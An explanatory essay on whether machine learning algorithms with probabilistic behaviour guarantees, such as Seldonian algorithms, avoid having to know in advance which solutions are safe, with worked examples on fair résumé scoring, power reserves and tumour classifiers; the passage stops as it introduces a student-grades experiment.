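# Do learning algorithms with behaviour guarantees escape the problem of working out which solutions are safe?

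## What the question asks

A machine learning algorithm takes data and returns a solution, such as a classifier that sorts tumours into benign and malignant, a set of weights for a neural network, or a policy, which chooses each action based on what it observes. Some learning algorithms come with a behaviour guarantee, which is a proof that the solution they return will not behave in a specified bad way, or that the chance of it doing so is below a stated limit. Engineers want such proofs for tasks where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as dosing insulin or steering a vehicle.

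The proofs often rely, however, on a set of solutions already known to be safe, and somebody has to work out what belongs in that set. If this is the hard part, the guarantee helps less than it seems to.

### Learning as a search

The goal of almost every learning algorithm has the same form, which Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, write as follows:

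θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ

Here θ is a solution, the feasible set Θ contains every solution the algorithm may return, and the objective f scores how well each one does the job. If the task is to fit a straight line to points, Θ contains every pair of slope and intercept, and f is the negative of the average squared error. If the task is to train a robot's controller, Θ might contain all neural networks of a certain shape, each with different weights, and f might measure how much work the robot gets done.

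The algorithm, written a, takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D). It has no direct access to f, which is an average over all the cases a solution could meet, so it can only estimate f from the sample it has. Much of what follows depends on the difference between f and this estimate.

Any such search involves a designer, who invents the algorithm, and a user, who applies it to a problem. The user may be a machine learning researcher, but may equally be a child with a LEGO robotics kit or a geologist who needs to predict landslides.

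### Three tasks that sound like one

It seems fair to ask that users know what they want to avoid. But "knowing what is undesirable" can mean any of these:

1. Defining harm. The user writes down a harm measure g, a function that gives each solution a number, above zero exactly when the solution behaves undesirably.
2. Computing the safe set. Somebody works out which solutions have g above zero and which do not. The safe set S contains all solutions whose harm measure is zero or below.
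3. Returning a safe solution. The algorithm outputs one solution, and that one has to lie in S.

An example from Thomas and colleagues shows the difference between defining harm and computing the set of safe solutions. A user wants to train a neural network to control a robot, and wants the robot to obey Asimov's first law, roughly that a robot may not harm a human. Defining harm looks manageable. The user could let g(θ) be the probability that the robot injures someone when network θ controls it, minus the largest probability the user will tolerate. (Whether people can really define harm that easily is a separate dispute.) Computing the safe set is harder. A network is a long list of numbers, and the user typically cannot tell from the list whether the robot will injure someone. So the user cannot restrict Θ to the harmless networks before training without deep knowledge of the robot's surroundings,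 what each network does in them, and how the learning algorithm works.

The wish is about outcomes, so working out which networks belong in S requires knowing how the world responds to what the robot does. Writing down g doesn't provide any of that knowledge.

Anyone who has computed the safe set S can easily return a safe solution by searching only inside it. But an algorithm that returns a safe network needs only one member of S and good evidence that it is a member. It doesn't need to determine whether any other network is safe. Whether behaviour guarantees escape the problem therefore depends on whether an algorithm can return a safe solution without anyone first computing S.

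### The objection and where it comes from

The objection began as criticism of earlier work by the same first author. *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* (Thomas, Dabney and colleagues, 2013) presented a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that searches for good policies. The method assumes that the region of safe policies is already known. Whenever an update would move the policy outside that region, the method projects it back in.

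In 2017 Thomas and colleagues wrote that this work assumed the safe set was given, and so avoided the question of how to compute it. They objected that determining which solutions are safe can be difficult, takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and "can sometimes be impossible". In 2019 *Science* published a revised account of the research by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Its supplement includes the robot example and, in section 2.2.2, repeats the objection almost word for word. The main addition is that the objection is also applied to a method by Le and colleagues, which starts from a given safe set too.

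Both versions state that the objection is limited, because restricting the feasible set can work well when users have detailed knowledge. Control theorists have methods that keep a system out of a predefined set of unsafe states, sometimes with certainty and sometimes with high probability. In the 2017 paper, "impossible" seems to mean that the user may never get the information needed to determine whether a solution lies in S. This is a weaker claim than saying that no procedure could determine it even with all the facts.

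### A safe set that moves

Nobody can draw the safe set of a robot's neural networks, but a second example from Thomas and colleagues is small enough to work through. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a number that describes the quality of their résumés, using a straight line with slope θ₁ and intercept θ₂. Applicants belong to group A or group B. The user considers a line discriminatory if it over-predicts for one group and under-predicts for the other, and measures this with

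d(θ) = (average over-prediction for A) − (average over-prediction for B).

The harm measure is g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, where ε is the largest gap the user accepts. This completes the definition of harm, and the user doesn't need to know anything about the applicants to write it.

Suppose, as in the example, that average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and that a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The safe set then follows from a few lines of algebra. The average prediction is θ₁ + θ₂ for group A and −θ₁ + θ₂ for group B. Subtracting the true averages gives over-predictions of θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 and −θ₁ + θ₂ + 1, and their difference is d(θ) = 2θ₁ − 2. If ε is 0.1, S consists of all lines with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05, whatever their intercept.

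The most accurate line is not among them. When both groups are equally large, its slope is 2/3, which makes d about −0.67, a large bias in favour of group B on a scale where aptitudes mostly run from −3 to 3. Thomas and colleagues found the same average bias when they fitted lines to 10,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 applicants each. More data would not have removed the bias, because it comes from aiming at accuracy alone.

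If résumés from group B instead overstated aptitude by half a point on average, which the user cannot see, the same algebra would give d(θ) = 1.5θ₁ − 2, and the safe slopes would run from about 1.27 to 1.40. Every line that was safe before would then be unsafe, although the definition of harm has not changed. S depends on the distribution of applicants, and the user has only a sample from it. Knowledge of that distribution is the detailed knowledge of the problem that the objection refers to.

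### Why a penalty does not settle it

The employer could instead drop S and put the harm into the objective. It would then maximise accuracy minus λ|d(θ)|, where the weight λ sets how much discrimination counts against a line. Optimisation researchers call this a soft constraint, because the algorithm may violate it when the gain in accuracy is large enough.

Somebody has to choose λ, but its scale means little to a user because its effect depends on the size of the prediction errors, which the user does not know in advance. The tolerance ε is in the units of prediction error, so an employer can judge what value is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues could find a suitable λ for the résumé example only by averaging results over 1,000 fresh data sets, whereas a user has only one data set. Halving that value left too much discrimination, and doubling it reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

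There may be no suitable penalty weight to find. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, consider minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. Every weight c below 1 then gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No value of c gives the right answer. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%, and tried twenty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or above. They grant that a finer search might have hit the target, so unlike the cosine example, this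 experiment shows only that finding a suitable weight can take many training runs.

Even with a perfectly chosen weight, finite data cause a further difficulty. Suppose a thousand candidate networks for the robot each injure someone on one day in a hundred, and the user has a hundred days of records for each. The chance that a given network has a clean record is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so about 370 of these dangerous networks look harmless. A penalty multiplies the harm recorded in the data, which is zero for these networks, so even an enormous weight has no effect on them.

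Searching among candidates makes this worse. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that estimating every candidate's risk and then taking the most ambitious one that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data understate. Checking each candidate separately at a fixed level of confidence does not fix this. Thomas and colleagues show that if each check has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate, the chance that the algorithm returns an unsafe one can be as high as 5% times the number of candidates, which is 100% for twenty candidates.

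There is some experimental evidence that penalties fail in this way. In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues simulated people with type 1 diabetes and had an algorithm adjust the policy that sets their insulin doses before meals. Although the algorithm's objective penalised low blood sugar, over 200 trials it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common than under the starting policy. The algorithm returned whichever policy it predicted would perform best, without checking how reliable the prediction was, so the result is weaker evidence against penalties combined with such a check than against penalties used alone. Replacing the penalty with a firm limit enforced on the training data would not be enough either. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for firm limits, concede that a model can respect one in training and break it on new cases.

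### What a guarantee can promise

Since a sample can always mislead, an algorithm that learns about safety from data cannot promise a safe solution with certainty. What it can offer is a behavioural constraint:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm returns a solution from the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability of returning an unsafe solution. Thomas and colleagues explain δ by imagining that someone collects many complete data sets from the same source and runs the algorithm on each. With δ at 0.05, at most about five in every hundred of the resulting solutions would behave undesirably.

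Chance enters this statement only through the data. Any particular network either lies in S or does not, so the statement does not mean that one network is 95% safe. Nor does it help a user to ask for a network that has a 95% probability of being in S. That probability is 0 or 1 for any given network, so the request amounts to asking for a member of S, and the user still needs the safe set.

Users limit the probability of accidents through g instead. For a tumour classifier, the user might define g to be zero or below exactly when the chance of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. The 0.1% describes how the classifier behaves, while δ describes how often the learning algorithm fails to deliver a classifier that meets this limit.

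Researchers disagree about how anyone could meet such a constraint without first computing S. One view is that nobody can, and that a guarantee like the one in *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* assumes the answer it appears to give. Thomas and colleagues hold that data can show which solutions are safe as long as the user can recognise harm, and they call algorithms built on this idea Seldonian. Prinster and colleagues use known-safe behaviour in place of the safe set. They start from a policy the user already trusts and use its record to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Others would derive the safe set from a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. The most pessimistic view is that no general procedure can sort all possible solutions into safe and unsafe, because the problem is undecidable.

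## The view that the guarantee presupposes the answer

Engineers had methods with behaviour guarantees long before anyone proposed Seldonian algorithms. The objection rests on what each of these older methods needs from its user before its proof applies. Thomas and colleagues reviewed them in 2017 and concluded that they need either the safe set itself or knowledge that many users don't have. This conclusion is right about most of the methods but less convincing about scenario methods, which can come close to meeting a behavioural constraint from samples alone.

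### Hard constraints need the safe set

A hard constraint is a limit on the feasible set: the algorithm may not return anything outside it. Projected Natural Actor-Critic, the 2013 method that first drew the objection, is a clear example. It searches for a good policy by repeatedly adjusting a list of parameters θ. At each step it estimates the direction in which a small change would improve performance fastest, moves that way, and then applies a projection:

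θₖ₊₁ = Π(θₖ + αₖwₖ)

Here wₖ is the estimated direction, αₖ is the step size, and Π returns the point in the safe set closest to the proposed parameters. If the proposed parameters are already in the set, Π returns them unchanged.

"Closest" depends on how one measures distance. The algorithm follows the natural gradient, which weighs a change in the parameters by how much it alters the policy's choice of actions. A matrix G holds these weights, and the projection minimises ½(y − x)ᵀG(y − x), where y is the proposal and x ranges over the safe set.

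Thomas and colleagues give a small example in which projecting with ordinary distance fails. The task is to minimise x₁² + 0.01x₂² − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂, where neither x₁ nor x₂ may be negative and their sum may not exceed 1. The best permitted point is roughly (0.06, 0.94). An algorithm that steps along the natural gradient but projects with ordinary distance drifts away from that point even when it starts there. It stays there if the projection uses the same measure of distance as the natural gradient.

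But the choice of projection only affects how well the final policy performs. Both projections return a point in the supplied set, so both are equally safe, and the proof of safety is very short: every policy lies in the set because the last operation put it there. Whether the set contains only harmless policies is a question the proof doesn't touch. The construction begins with the words "If we are given a closed convex set". (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and closed if it includes its own boundary.)

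One of the experiments shows where such a set might come from. Some people with spinal cord injuries can regain movement through electrical stimulation of their muscles, and Thomas and colleagues searched for a policy that stimulates six muscles to move a simulated arm to a target. Certain stimulations can dislocate a real arm, but the simulator did not model dislocation, so simulated practice could not have revealed the danger. To limit the force on the upper arm bone, the researchers therefore capped the combined size of certain pairs of gains, the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts.

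Without these caps, the algorithm scored better on average over ten runs. It settled on a policy that reached the target quickly but could cause short, large spikes in the muscle forces around the shoulder. The projected version stayed within the caps, as the proof guarantees. Whether the caps are tight enough to protect a shoulder depends on the researchers' judgement about anatomy.

Users could instead give examples of good and bad behaviour and let software infer the limits. Thomas and colleagues mention this option but object that it gives no practical guarantee of how good the inferred limits will be.

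### Chance constraints need the distribution

For many tasks no solution is harmless in every circumstance. Since the 1950s, researchers in optimisation have dealt with this through chance constraints, which limit the probability of harm:

minimise f(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to Pr( h(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − p

Here f is a cost, and W stands for the circumstances the solution θ will meet, such as the world a robot faces tomorrow. The function h is above zero when θ causes harm in those circumstances, and p is the largest acceptable probability of harm.

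A chance constraint has a similar formula to a behavioural constraint, but its randomness comes from W instead of the data, so the probability describes a single solution, not the learning algorithm. The solutions that satisfy a chance constraint therefore form a safe set like any other, with a harm measure equal to the probability of harm minus p. The user has to know the distribution of W to work out which solutions belong to that set.

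Suppose a grid operator wants to hold enough reserve power that a shortfall exceeds it at most 5% of the time. If shortfalls follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the operator needs about 165 megawatts. If the standard deviation is really 150, shortfalls will exceed that reserve about 14% of the time. The operator could not have discovered this from the calculation, which correctly gives the reserve needed for a standard deviation of 100.

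Geng and Xie (2019) review these methods for electric power systems in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. They address the assumption bluntly, writing that probability distributions are models that "exist only in our imagination", whereas data exist in reality.

Geng and Xie also report a difficulty that strengthens the original objection. A user who knows the distribution exactly may still be unable to compute the safe set, because accurately calculating the probability of harm for even one candidate can take an impractical amount of computation. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. They suggest the only easy case may be a single linear constraint with normally distributed uncertainty.

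### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

An ambiguous chance constraint requires less knowledge of the distribution. The user names a set of distributions that should include the true one, and the solution must keep the probability of harm below p under all of them. If the grid operator knows only that the standard deviation lies between 100 and 150 megawatts, the reserve has to be about 247 megawatts. If the standard deviation could be as high as 400, the reserve rises to about 658, and the operator has to keep more power stations idle.

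Researchers choose the set of distributions in several ways. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) describes earlier work that assumes the true distribution lies within a stated distance of a known reference distribution. Others choose a set around the observed data. A parameter controls the size of the set, and *Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty* (2020) explains that this also controls how conservative the answer is.

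The review *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) illustrates why the caution is useful. It describes tests on a covering problem for which researchers could compute the true probabilities. When samples were small enough to keep the problem solvable, solutions that met the limit in the sample often violated it under the true probabilities.

Robust optimisation does not use probabilities. The user lists the circumstances that could arise, and the solution must be harmless in every one. Thomas and colleagues object that most such methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of circumstances that very probably contains the real one. *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023), written by specialists in the field, similarly says that a badly chosen set can make the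 optimisation problem impossible to solve in reasonable time or the solution far too cautious.

The same paper describes a partial solution, which is to use data to build a set of distributions that contains the true distribution with high probability. The user then no longer needs prior knowledge to justify the set, but the data must still be representative.

### An example in which caution does not help

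The résumé example of Thomas and colleagues shows that choosing a smaller set well inside the safe set can fail. A defender of hard constraints could suggest this approach because users wouldn't need to know the exact safe set. If they were unsure where its boundary was, they could stay far away from it.

Even the original safe set has a price in accuracy. Aptitude Y has variance 1 around the group averages of 1 and −1, and the résumé score adds standard normal noise Z. For a line through the origin with slope s, the prediction error is s(Y + Z) − Y, which equals (s − 1)Y + sZ. The average of Y² over both groups is 2 and the average of Z² is 1, so the mean squared error is

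2(s − 1)² + s²

The mean squared error is lowest, at 0.667, when the slope is 2/3, the value that least squares, the standard fitting method, approaches as the data grow. At 0.95, the lowest slope that is safe with a tolerance of 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.9075. The employer therefore has to accept a mean squared error at least 36% larger to keep the gap between the groups' average errors within the tolerance.

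Employers who noticed the gap might suspect the usual causes of bias, but Thomas and colleagues rule these out. The groups are equally large, the data are accurate, no curve would predict better than the straight line, and the algorithm never sees which group an applicant belongs to. The gap arises because the most accurate line tends to over-predict for people with low aptitude and under-predict for people with high aptitude, and group B has more people with low aptitude. Fitting a separate line for each group would remove the gap, given enough data, but the employer would then need to know each new applicant's group, which résumés usually don't state.

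No line is safe both when the scores are unbiased and when they overstate group B's aptitude by half a point. An employer who can't rule out either situation therefore can't ensure safety by choosing a smaller set of lines, and a robust method that had to satisfy both would find no solution. The employer would have to raise the tolerance to 2/7, or about 0.29, for any slope to work in both situations, and at that tolerance only a slope of 8/7 would.

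This is the best evidence for the claim that nobody can know S without knowing the distribution. It depends on a tight tolerance and two quite different situations, so it doesn't show that caution always fails. In the grid example, a large enough reserve covers every standard deviation on the list, and its only drawback is the expense.

A soft constraint has the same dependence, though it is less visible. In the simulations by Thomas and colleagues, the smallest penalty weight λ that brought the average gap within 0.1 was about 4.9.

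Their weight of 4.9 is best read as a result of their simulation, since calculating it directly from their printed formula and the true distribution gives about 0.85. More importantly, the right weight changes with the applicants. If group B's scores are inflated by half a point, the same calculation gives about 2.0, and an employer who kept the weight at 0.85 would be left with a gap of about 0.60 in favour of group B. Multiobjective methods compute a range of trade-offs between accuracy and discrimination, but the employer still has to choose one.

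### Sampling as a substitute for knowledge

Scenario methods are the hardest case for the objection, since their users need neither the safe set nor the distribution. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, describe the procedure. Draw N independent samples of the circumstances W, demand that the solution be harmless in every one of them, and choose the best solution that meets all N demands. It is enough to take

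N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/δ) + k)

samples, where k is the number of adjustable quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the solution then causes harm in at most a fraction p of all circumstances, including those nobody sampled.

Defining the harm measure as the probability of harm minus p gives a behavioural constraint of the kind Seldonian algorithms aim to satisfy. The user does not supply the safe set S, so the claim that a guarantee must presuppose S is false, at least for problems that meet the theorem's conditions.

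The main condition is convexity, which means that if two solutions are harmless in given circumstances, every mixture of the two must also be harmless in those circumstances. When this holds, at most k of the N samples determine the solution, and removing any other sample would leave it unchanged. Roughly speaking, the remaining samples then test a solution that was chosen without them. Neural networks don't meet the condition, because averaging the weights of two harmless networks can produce one that behaves quite differently. Even if they did, a network with a million weights would need more than 200 million samples for a p of 1%.

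Campi and colleagues design a compensator, a device that cancels noise, for a system whose four parameters are uncertain. They set p to 1% and δ to one in ten billion. With these values and three adjustable quantities, the formula gives 5,206 samples. The resulting compensator keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems.

However, that 1% refers to a distribution the researchers chose themselves, by describing the possible systems with a formula and sampling evenly from it. If real systems clustered in the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover, it would still be true but of little use to their owners. In a case like this, a useful guarantee still depends on knowing enough about the problem to choose a suitable sampler.

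The guarantee presupposes less when the samples are records of real events, the setting Geng and Xie concentrate on. It still assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution as the circumstances in which people will use the solution. Geng and Xie also point out that the required number of samples grows in proportion to 1/p. This can make the method impractical for medical experiments or NASA's tests, where a single data point may take months or a great deal of money to obtain.

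In 2017 Thomas and colleagues objected that scenario methods and related methods tend to assume convexity. That objection applies less now, because Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the guarantee to non-convex problems by calculating its strength only after the solution is known. The user looks for the smallest group of samples that would have produced the same solution on its own. The guarantee is strong if a few samples are enough, and it weakens as more are needed.

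The extension has drawbacks of its own. According to *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents software for convex problems, finding that group is the hardest step of the calculation even for those problems. Users also can't know beforehand what probability of harm the method will certify. The theory in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) still assumes that some solution satisfies all the sampled demands, however many samples there are. That assumption may fail in a task where every available solution sometimes causes harm.

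Thomas and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, no variant of chance constraints could handle the résumé example. The gap in that example is an average over many people, but a scenario method checks a solution against one sample at a time, and one applicant's data cannot establish that a line over-predicts for one group on average. Convexity is not the obstacle, since both the squared error and the size of the gap are convex in the slope and intercept.

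By 2019 Thomas and colleagues had softened their criticism. They wrote that chance-constrained algorithms are "mostly limited" to users with significant knowledge of the problem, and they acknowledged that data-driven robust optimisation had also produced high-probability guarantees. Those guarantees covered only convex constraints and objectives that excluded the regression, classification and reinforcement learning tasks in their paper.

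### Where the knowledge exists

The natural reply to the objection is that in many fields people do know which solutions are safe. PID controllers, the most common controllers in industry, have only three gains, and Thomas and colleagues note that engineers with a model of the system can calculate which gains keep it stable. An algorithm that searches only among those gains for the best ones is useful, and it requires no knowledge that the engineers lack. For more complicated systems, engineers can derive safe regions from a world model through reachability analysis, or use shields that override dangerous actions.

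In a test of this kind in the 2013 paper, Thomas and colleagues conservatively estimated which gains should keep the uBot-5, a two-armed balancing robot, from falling over. They then let two algorithms, one unconstrained and one with the projection, search for the best gains in a crude simulation with random arm movements. The unconstrained algorithm often left the estimated region, and the robot fell. In one run it fell four times, although the algorithm received a large penalty for each fall and eventually found gains inside the region. With the projection, the simulated robot never fell. The controller had only two gains, so the researchers could draw the whole space of policies on a page, which nobody can do for a neural network.

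Chance constraints also have a long practical record, and Geng and Xie list successful applications in power systems, chemical processing, water management and control engineering. In the arm experiment, the researchers used their knowledge to protect the shoulder from a danger that was absent from the simulated data, so a method that relied on those data alone would have had no basis for avoiding it.

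Thomas and colleagues object that the older methods require the user to know which solutions are safe. A control engineer can be expected to know the stable region of a controller, but a geologist or employer using a learning algorithm usually can't identify the safe solutions, and the older methods give them little help in doing so.

The résumé example shows that the employer cannot write down S beforehand, but the employer can still estimate a line's gap from a sample. With 500 past applicants from each group, the estimated gap for a line of slope 1 has a standard error of about 0.06. The true gap is zero in the original situation and −0.5 when group B's scores are inflated, so the employer could easily distinguish the two situations. Confirming that the gap is within 0.1 is harder, because a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.12 to either side of the estimate. The employer would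 need more applicants or a looser tolerance to certify even a perfectly fair line.

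## The view that recognising harm is enough

The employer can test a line on past applicants without knowing the safe set, and Thomas and colleagues based their 2017 answer to the objection on this ability. The user defines the harm measure g, and the algorithm uses data to test whether a solution satisfies it. They write that the user "need only be able to recognize undesirable behavior" and does not have to know which solutions cause it.

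Seldonian algorithms take their name from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Seldon lives in a universe where Asimov's laws of robotics have failed to control machines adequately. Thomas and colleagues say the laws failed because they made no allowance for probability.

### A constraint on algorithms

Machine learning usually starts from a search for the best solution in a feasible set. Thomas and colleagues start one level higher, with the designer's search for a good algorithm:

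maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in A, subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n

This is called the Seldonian optimisation problem. The set A contains every algorithm the designer considers, and f now scores algorithms, for example by the average accuracy of the solutions they return. Each of the n behavioural constraints has its own harm measure and δ, and each holds separately. A user who wants two limits to hold together with a single probability can combine them into one harm measure that is above zero whenever a solution breaks either limit.

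Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues count an algorithm as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and tries to do well on f.

One of the two simpler formulations considered first would require Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe solutions. For a given solution θ, this probability is always 0 or 1, so the user would again need to know S.

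The other formulation would let the algorithm return any solution that the data show to be safe with, say, 95% confidence. But the chance that an unsafe solution passes can grow with the number of candidates tested, to as much as δ (here 5%) times that number. With twenty slightly unsafe candidates, this chance reaches 100% if no two ever pass on the same data. Even if they pass independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

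A behavioural constraint avoids this problem because it applies to the one solution the algorithm returns after its search. The designer has to account for everything the algorithm did to find that solution.

### What the user supplies

The user doesn't know the value of g for any solution, so the designer has to provide another way to specify g. Thomas and colleagues built three interfaces for this purpose for the algorithms in their 2019 *Science* paper.

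For regression, the user supplies a formula that estimates the harm of any solution from data. The estimates may be noisy, but their average must equal g. In the résumé example, the algorithm pairs each past applicant from group A with one from group B. For each pair, it subtracts the line's over-prediction for the group B applicant from its over-prediction for the group A applicant. The average of these differences estimates the gap d(θ). The gap cannot be estimated from one applicant's data, which is why the example was difficult for scenario methods.

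For classification, the user types an expression. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website on which the researchers explain their work, gives this example:

| FN[male] − FN[female] | ≤ 0.1

FN is the false negative rate. For a classifier that predicts which students will get high grades, this is the share of students with high grades who it wrongly predicts will get low ones. The expression limits the difference between the rates for men and women to ten percentage points.

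For reinforcement learning, the user can look through records of what happened and label the bad ones. On the website, a medical researcher marks the days on which a patient's blood sugar fell below the threshold for hypoglycaemia, meaning dangerously low blood sugar. If r′(H) is −1 when the record H contains something bad and 0 otherwise, the harm measure is

g(θ) = E[ r′(H) | θ₀ ] − E[ r′(H) | θ ]

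where E stands for the average and θ₀ is the policy already in use. If 10% of days are bad under the current policy and 12% would be bad under the new one, g is −0.10 + 0.12, or 0.02. That is above zero, so the new policy is unsafe. The researcher doesn't need to know why a policy causes bad days, although it is a separate question whether such labels capture everything that matters.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

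The regression algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data D into two parts, D₁ and D₂. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in D₁ and 80% in D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate solution.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm measure that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the safety test.
4. Return the candidate if the upper bound is zero or below. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

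The split matters because a candidate may look good on D₁ partly by luck, and a test on D₁ would include the same luck. D₂ plays no part in choosing the candidate, so the safety test is as reliable as a test of a solution chosen before D₂ was collected.

The algorithm returns an unsafe solution only if the candidate's harm measure is above zero while the calculated upper bound is zero or below. The true value then exceeds the bound, which happens with probability at most δ.

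This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate, on convexity, or on the number of adjustable parameters. If harm is measured in the same way, the safety test needs no more data for a network with a million weights than for a straight line. The scenario guarantee for convex problems, by contrast, would need more samples for every additional weight.

How the algorithm chooses the candidate does affect the algorithm's usefulness, because the user gets no solution if the candidate fails the test. The algorithm therefore looks for the most accurate line among those it predicts will pass. One version doubles the margin of error when making this prediction, since a line chosen for its results on D₁ will often do worse on D₂.

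This is how the algorithm avoids computing S. The safety test examines one solution and leaves the status of all the others unknown.

### A worked safety test

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that misses at most 5% of malignant tumours, and accepts a 5% chance (δ = 0.05) that the algorithm returns one that misses more. The harm measure is the probability of missing a malignant tumour minus 0.05. The hospital sets aside 1,000 records of malignant tumours for the safety test, and the candidate classifier misses 20 of them.

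Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. It holds for any distribution as long as the measurements lie within a known range. If the classifier misses a share h of m tumours, the upper bound on its true miss rate is

h + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 20 misses in 1,000 records, the bound is 0.02 + √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 5.9%. This is above the 5% limit, so the algorithm returns NSF. If the hospital had set aside 2,000 records and the candidate had missed 40, the bound would be 0.02 + √(2.996 / 4,000), or about 4.7%, and the algorithm would return the classifier. The observed miss rate is 2% in both cases, so NSF in the first case means that the test could not rule out a miss rate above 5% with the required confidence, not that the classifier is dangerous.

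If the hospital trains another classifier after NSF and tests it on the same 1,000 records, the problem of testing many candidates returns. After two attempts, the chance of returning an unsafe classifier could be as high as 10%. To keep the original guarantee, the hospital must use fresh records or divide δ between the attempts in advance.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a lot of data when the limit is strict. Even a classifier that missed no tumours would need 600 records to pass with a limit of 5%, and about 1.5 million with a limit of 0.1%. Much of this requirement comes from the inequality rather than the problem itself. When each record is either a hit or a miss, an exact bound can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses in a fixed number of independent trials. With no misses, the exact calculation needs 59 records for the 5% limit and 2,995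 for the 0.1% limit. With 20 misses in 1,000, it gives a bound of about 2.9%, so the first classifier would have passed. The advantage of Hoeffding's inequality is that it also covers graded measures of harm, such as the size of a prediction error.

### Approximate guarantees

Thomas and colleagues propose a compromise for users with too little data to use Hoeffding's inequality. The algorithm can instead use an approximate bound, such as one from Student's t-test, which adds a margin based on how much the measurements vary. They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions. The t-test assumes that the average of the measurements follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for large samples of most kinds of data.

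For the hospital's first 1,000 records, the t-test gives an upper bound of about 2.7%, so a quasi-Seldonian algorithm would return the classifier. The t-test also needed far less data when Thomas and colleagues simulated the résumé example, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ at 0.05. They ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned an unsafe line, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. The t-test version needed only about 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%.

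The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and the sample is small. Suppose a classifier misses 6% of malignant tumours and the hospital tests it on ten records. It will catch all ten about 54% of the time. The measurements then don't vary, so the t-test adds no margin and gives an upper bound of zero. The algorithm would return this unsafe classifier more than half the time, although δ is 5%.

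Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by pointing out that scientists routinely use them, even in high-risk medical research. They admit that users might not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on, and they ask researchers to state these clearly. They also object to relabelling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by adding a condition that the data be normally distributed, when real data will meet that condition only approximately.

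### When the algorithm returns no solution

NSF needs a value of g to be an allowed answer. In the 2017 paper, g(NSF) is above zero, so returning NSF would always violate the behavioural constraint. This must be a misprint, because Thomas and colleagues later state that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, g(NSF) ≤ 0, so NSF counts as safe, as intended.

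An algorithm that always returns NSF ("No Solution Found") satisfies every behavioural constraint but is useless. Thomas and colleagues rely on the objective f to rule it out, since a sensible f gives such an algorithm a low score. Users therefore need to know how often an algorithm finds a solution with the amount of data they have, as well as whether it satisfies the constraints.

Whether No Solution Found (NSF) is a safe output depends on what happens next. In many applications, the user can keep using a baseline, such as the insulin settings a doctor has already chosen. The risk is then no greater than before, although a harmful baseline remains harmful. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable where NSF is not an acceptable answer and some other decision has to be made.

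NSF is also the right response when a user asks for something impossible. The employer might want both the average predictions and the average prediction errors to be nearly equal for the two groups. In the résumé example, the average predictions differ by 2θ₁ and the average errors by 2θ₁ − 2. These differences are always 2 apart, so no line can bring both close to zero. A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints would return NSF with high probability, however much data it had.

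### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the regression algorithm on data from 43,303 students in Brazil. It used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters at university, on a scale from 0 to 4. The harm was a difference between the average prediction errors for women and men, and the user accepted a difference of at most 0.05 grade points, with δ set to 0.05.

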